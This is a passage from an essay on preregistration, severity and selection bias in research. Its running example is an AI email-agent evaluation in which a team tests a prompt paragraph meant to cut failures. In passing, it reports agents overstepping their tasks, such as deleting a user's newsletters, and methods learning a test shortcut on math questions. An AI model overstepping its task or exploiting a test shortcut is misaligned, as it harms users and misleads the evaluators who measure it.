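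Widespread endorsement does not prove that registration works. Vaccaro also cites evidence that registered studies in psychology tend to report smaller effects and more null results than unregistered ones. Registration could explain this difference by curbing selective reporting, but more careful researchers may also be more likely to register.

Suppose the paragraph does nothing, and the team runs the third round ten times on different scenarios and reports only the best result. Each round has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant fall, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. A reader who sees only the successful round can't tell how much to discount it. The team could cheat by privately registering all ten rounds, but some registries make this harder. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate registrations, and the Open Science Framework makes registrations public after a set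 period.

An independent test on new scenarios would be better evidence than the team's own registered test. The runs are cheap, but writing the scenarios takes a lot of work. Even with 326 scenarios and one run per prompt, the third round needs 978 runs, which would cost $978 at a dollar each. If each scenario takes a person 20 minutes to write and check, all 326 will take about 109 hours. Few readers will do that work to check somebody else's paragraph, but the team can register its own test in an afternoon.

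## Does it matter that the hypothesis came after the data?

If the email team registered a third round on fresh scenarios, almost everyone would accept it as a test. The second round is more controversial because it used the scenarios that had suggested the paragraph. Calling its result exploratory implies that the order of events weakened it, and some psychologists and statisticians believe it did. Others think the strength of the result depends on whether the test could have exposed a false claim, regardless of when somebody thought of the claim. The psychologist Mark Rubin disputes parts of both positions.

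### Using the same data twice

Wagenmakers and colleagues (2012) complained in *An Agenda for Purely Confirmatory Research* that psychologists almost never commit to an analysis before they see their data. They can then adjust the analysis until it gives the result they hoped for. This makes the usual statistical tests impossible to interpret, and readers cannot tell how much the analysis was adjusted. In *A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, Wagenmakers writes that researchers doing exploratory work use the data once to find a hypothesis and again to test it, so the hypothesis generally does well.

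Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017) argue in *The Preregistration Revolution* that testing a hypothesis on the data that suggested it is circular reasoning, and that the resulting p-value has no clear meaning. A p-value below 0.05 is much weaker evidence if it comes from one of 20 tests than from a single test, and the count should include tests the researcher would have run if the data had looked different. A researcher who finds that one of five health outcomes improved can easily decide afterwards that it was the most relevant one. An honest researcher may not notice doing this, because people who know a result tend to believe they would have predicted it.

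Wagenmakers accepts that a theory can gain support from data collected before anyone thought of it, provided those data did not help to shape it. Wagenmakers also grants that a perfectly rational statistician, who had assigned a probability to every possible hypothesis in advance, would not need preregistration. Real people cannot do this, and they find an explanation more plausible once they know it fits the data.

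The rule is awkward to apply to the email team because the second round's 24 failures were new data, produced after the team wrote its paragraph. However, the team used the first-round count of 40 twice, as the reason for the fix and as the baseline for judging it. With a concurrent control as the baseline instead, the team could fairly test whether the paragraph works on these 200 scenarios. A claim about other scenarios would still rest on the cases that suggested the paragraph.

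Rubin (2024), in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*, defends a narrower rule, under which researchers may test a hypothesis on the same data that suggested it, as long as the new test's result is independent of the result that prompted the hypothesis. The reasoning is circular only if researchers use the same result both to propose the hypothesis and to further support it. Even then, Rubin argues, the mistake is in the conclusion about the theory and does not change the statistical test's error rate.

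By this rule too, the team's use of the 40 failures is partly circular, and a concurrent control would fix that. But placing the mistake in the conclusion instead of the test does not help the company much. It wants to know whether the paragraph will protect its users, and Rubin agrees that this kind of conclusion can be wrong.

### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers have an older version of this argument. A theory predicts an observation that nobody used to build it, and accommodates one that it was designed to fit. John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions impressed only "the ignorant vulgar", and John Maynard Keynes called their advantage "altogether imaginary". Charles Sanders Peirce and the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot disagreed. Mill and Keynes have a reasonable case, since a theory fits a set of facts equally well whether or not its author knew them.

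Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain how prediction can nevertheless count for more. Any set of measurements mixes a real pattern with noise. A curve drawn through every point fits the noise too, which is called overfitting, and it will do badly on the next few points. Someone who correctly predicts new points has probably avoided overfitting, so a successful prediction is evidence that the author built the theory carefully. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting.

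The email team could have responded to its 40 failures by writing 40 instructions, such as one forbidding the agent to delete a particular newsletter. That list might remove every failure in the second round without helping anyone else. The team's 21-word rule can fit far fewer accidents of the test, so a good result for it deserves more confidence than the same result for the list, even though both would have come after the data.

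Short rules can overfit too. The shortcut that Ding and colleagues' methods learned for the LiveMath questions fits in one sentence, but it was useless on questions that lacked one kind of answer option. The email team cannot tell from the length of its paragraph whether it has found a general fix or a pattern in its own templates.

### Severity

The philosopher Deborah Mayo evaluates evidence by how severely it tests a claim. A claim has passed a severe test if it would probably have failed, or passed less well, had it been false. Rubin (2025) summarises this idea in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* before criticising how others use it.

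Suppose a team claims that its agent oversteps in fewer than 5% of scenarios, runs 10 scenarios and sees no failures. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the claim would be false, but the chance of seeing no failures would still be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so this is a weak test of the claim. With 60 scenarios, that chance falls to 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, which makes the test severe.

Now suppose the team ran 20 separate batches of 60 scenarios and reported only one clean batch. If the true rate were 5%, there would be about a 61% chance of at least one clean batch. The 60 successful runs in the report would look the same as before, but they would be poor evidence. To judge severity, a reader has to know what else the team did and what it would have done with other results.

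Mayo applies severity to a particular claim, given a particular test and result, and the claim can be made after the test. So the second round can be a fairly severe test of whether the paragraph helps on these 200 scenarios but a weak test of whether it helps in general. On these scenarios, a single useless wording would produce so large a drop only about 2% of the time.

Lakens builds on this idea by arguing that a deviation from the plan can raise or lower a test's severity. Adding an unplanned concurrent control would make it harder for a useless paragraph to pass, while dropping every scenario in which the agent asked a question and got no reply might make it easier. On this view, preregistration is useful because it lets outsiders compare the plan with what the team did and judge the severity themselves.

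Mayo's standard can be demanding in practice. If a team does not report how many wordings it tried, nobody can work out the error rate of its test, and Mayo calls the severity of such a test "low because we don't have a clue how to compute it". Nosek and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about p-values.

Lakens and others also appeal to the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that scientists should try to refute their theories. Rubin replies that Popper meant something else by severity, which he measured as:

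severity = p(e, hb) / p(e, b)

Here p(e, hb) is the probability of the evidence e given the hypothesis h and the background knowledge b, and p(e, b) is its probability given the background knowledge alone. Suppose h is the hypothesis that the paragraph removes two-fifths of failures in these scenarios, and e is a drop of at least 16 failures. If h is true, the probability of e is about one half. If background knowledge gives no reason to expect any effect, it is about 2%, so the ratio is 25. Neither number depends on when the team thought of the paragraph or on whether it hid nine other attempts. Rubin concludes that preregistration does not help assess severity in Popper's sense.

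Popper also wanted a test to compare the hypothesis with a serious rival that predicts a different result. In the email example, the most serious rival hypothesis is that the paragraph works only on scenarios like these 200. That hypothesis predicts the same drop, so the general claim is also untested by Popper's standard.

Rubin follows Popper in relying on criticism from other scientists to deal with researchers who pick out favourable results. Mayo objects that such researchers are not sincerely trying to find flaws in their claims, and that Popper leaves catching them to people's judgement. This objection seems right for AI evaluations, because outsiders can criticise the email team's paragraph, scenarios and grader, but they cannot allow for nine discarded wordings they have never heard of.

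### Do discarded tests count?

Rubin argues that discarded tests do not affect the Type I error rate of the test a researcher reports. A Type I error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, such as "this paragraph has no effect". If a 20-sided die first shows an 8 on the twentieth throw, the chance of an 8 on that throw was still 5%, even though the chance of at least one 8 in 20 throws is about 64%. In the same way, on Rubin's account, a claim about one hypothesis based on one test has the error rate of one test, however many others went unreported. The higher rate applies only to a claim about the whole set, for example that at least one of ten wordings works.

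Suppose 100 teams each try ten useless wordings, and each team reports its best one if it cuts the count by at least 16. About 20 of the 1,000 wordings will do so, which is Rubin's 2%. But about 10 of the 100 teams will report a false success, compared with about 2 if each team had tried a single wording. Rubin's figure is correct as the error rate per test, but a reader who sees only reported successes needs the error rate per team.

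Rubin's argument also covers only whether there is an effect, and the email team wants to know how large it is. Selection biases the estimated size even if every individual test is sound. *The Random Analyst* (Biau, 2026) demonstrates this with a simple model in which a researcher has many ways of estimating the same quantity, each correct on average, and reports the largest estimate. In one example, the true value is 0 and there are 2,981 candidate estimates, each from 100 observations with a standard deviation of 1. An estimate chosen in advance averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 0.100. The largest estimate averages about 0.354, with a standard deviation of only 0.033.

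If other researchers repeated the whole search on new data, their results would therefore agree closely, and all of them would be wrong by about the same amount. Their results would agree more closely than those of researchers who each fixed one analysis in advance, even though two searches would choose the same analysis only once in 2,981 times. The same could happen with prompts. If three companies each tried ten useless wordings and reported the best, each would probably find an improvement of a few points, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

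Biau argues that a data-dependent choice causes bias when the random fluctuations that influenced the choice also affect the reported result. If the researcher chooses an analysis on one sample and applies it to an independent sample, the choice still depends on data, but this bias disappears.

In the email example, luck in the first-round runs helped determine which failures the team read, and it also affected the count of 40. A concurrent control breaks that link. Luck in which scenarios the team wrote is more persistent, because it shaped the paragraph and affected both counts.

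New scenarios would break this link too, but Biau also assumes that every candidate analysis, if fixed in advance, would approach the true value as the data grew. That assumption fails for scenarios from the team's templates if the templates differ systematically from what users ask.

### When researchers may change the plan

Rubin also criticises the severity argument on its own terms. Advocates of preregistration call it "a plan, not a prison", meaning that researchers may depart from it for good reasons. Rubin replies that such a plan no longer has a known error rate. Suppose researchers register Student's t-test, which compares two averages and assumes that the two groups have equal spread. They then find that the spreads are unequal and switch to Welch's version, which does not need that assumption. If they repeated the study many times, they would sometimes use one test and sometimes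 the other, and other samples would prompt other changes.

The chance of at least one false alarm from k independent tests at threshold α is 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ. Here k is unknown, so Rubin concludes that a registration doesn't help readers judge severity. This conclusion applies even to a study that followed its plan, if the researchers would have changed the plan for a different sample. It would cover most registered studies, since research in five fields found that on average about three-quarters of them deviated from their plans at least once.

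The formula does not fit this example very well, because it applies to a researcher who runs all k tests and reports a finding if any of them is significant. A researcher who switches to Welch's test runs only one test on each sample. If 30% of samples lead to a switch, the overall false alarm rate is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 5% = 5%, provided that unequal spread gives no clue to which way the result leans. A researcher who picks whichever test gives the smaller p-value can raise the rate, but with two tests it cannot exceed 10%.

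The reason for the switch therefore matters. Mayo and the statistician David Cox argue that researchers need no correction if they chose an analysis because its assumptions suit the data better, but do need one if they chose it because it gave a more significant result. Rubin points out that both can be true, in which case a critic has to guess at the researcher's motives. Critics won't have to guess if an evaluation team makes its amendments outcome-blind, because a better result then cannot have been the motive.

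Nosek and colleagues give a more practical answer. They imagine a researcher who plans to test 100 infants but recruits only 60, some of whom fall asleep, which the plan did not cover. If the researcher reports these changes, readers can see most of the original plan and judge what the changes did. They would know much less without a plan. Rubin is right that readers still cannot calculate an exact error rate, but the rate is far easier to judge when its uncertainty comes from two disclosed changes than when it could reflect any number of hidden choices.

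Preregistering an analysis does not make it valid, though. In *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (2021), Devezer, Navarro and colleagues note that a deviation can correct a faulty plan, but can also add data-dependent choices that invalidate the result.

Rubin's objection applies more strongly to the email team than to the researchers with the t-test. In effect, the team's procedure was to find a fix whenever the agent did badly and then test again. Because the team never wrote down how many fixes it would try, which cases it would use, or when it would give up, nobody can calculate how often that procedure would approve a useless paragraph. The team could use simulation to estimate the error rate of a plan that allowed one wording and one rerun, with a stated pass mark.

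### Does the label add anything to full disclosure?

On any of these views, the 12% failure rate in the second round is not an estimate of how often the agent will overstep in new scenarios. The views differ on what the second round does support, and on whether the word "exploratory" helps a reader who already has the full amendment record.

| View | What the second round supports | What the label adds to a full account |
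|---|---|---|
| Data cannot test the idea they suggested | The paragraph is worth testing. A concurrent control would be needed to show that it helps even on these scenarios. | A necessary warning, because people underestimate how far the data shaped their ideas |
| Severity is what matters | The paragraph probably helps on these scenarios, if the team tried one wording and nothing else changed. | Little, because readers can judge the severity of each claim |
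| Accommodation is risky when it overfits | A short, general rule fits these cases. | A hint about the team's method, which readers can examine directly |
| Only the reported test has an error rate | A claim about these scenarios, if the calculation matches how the team ran the test. | Nothing |
| Luck must not enter both the choice and the result | The count of 24 is free of first-round luck, but not of luck in which scenarios the team wrote. | Nothing, because it does not identify which kind of luck remains |

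*A critique of using the labels confirmatory and exploratory* (2022) points out that "exploratory" can refer to whether researchers stated their hypothesis in advance or to whether they planned the analysis in advance, and that people often treat the two as the same. *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses* (Ledgerwood, 2018) explains that registering a prediction makes it possible to show that a theory is wrong, while registering an analysis controls the rate of false alarms. The email team planned its second count in advance and expected it to fall. The result is still exploratory because the team had written the fix for these same scenarios, a reason the label alone does not convey.

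Scientists clearly care about the history of a hypothesis. *State of the field* (2013), a review of the debate over prediction, describes an imagined scientist who falsely claims to have predicted a result that was already known. The philosopher Michael Gardner compared lies of this kind to fabricating data. A scientist would gain little from such a lie if it made no difference whether they had predicted the result or fitted a hypothesis to it afterwards.

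The best explanation is that readers use this history to estimate things they cannot see, such as how many ideas a researcher discarded and how closely the surviving one was tailored to the data. A full amendment record gives them that information directly, so the label adds nothing for readers who have read the record and trust it. It is still very informative for those who read only the abstract.

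The label "confirmatory" can also mislead. Rubin warns that a registered prediction may get too much credit when it was only a lucky guess. If the email team's paragraph passes a registered test on new scenarios from the old templates, the team can properly call the result confirmatory, but a hurried reader may assume that it covers every office task. The team can prevent both misunderstandings by describing its second round as "exploratory, because we wrote the instruction after reading failures in these scenarios", and a successful third round as "confirmatory for new scenarios from the same templates".
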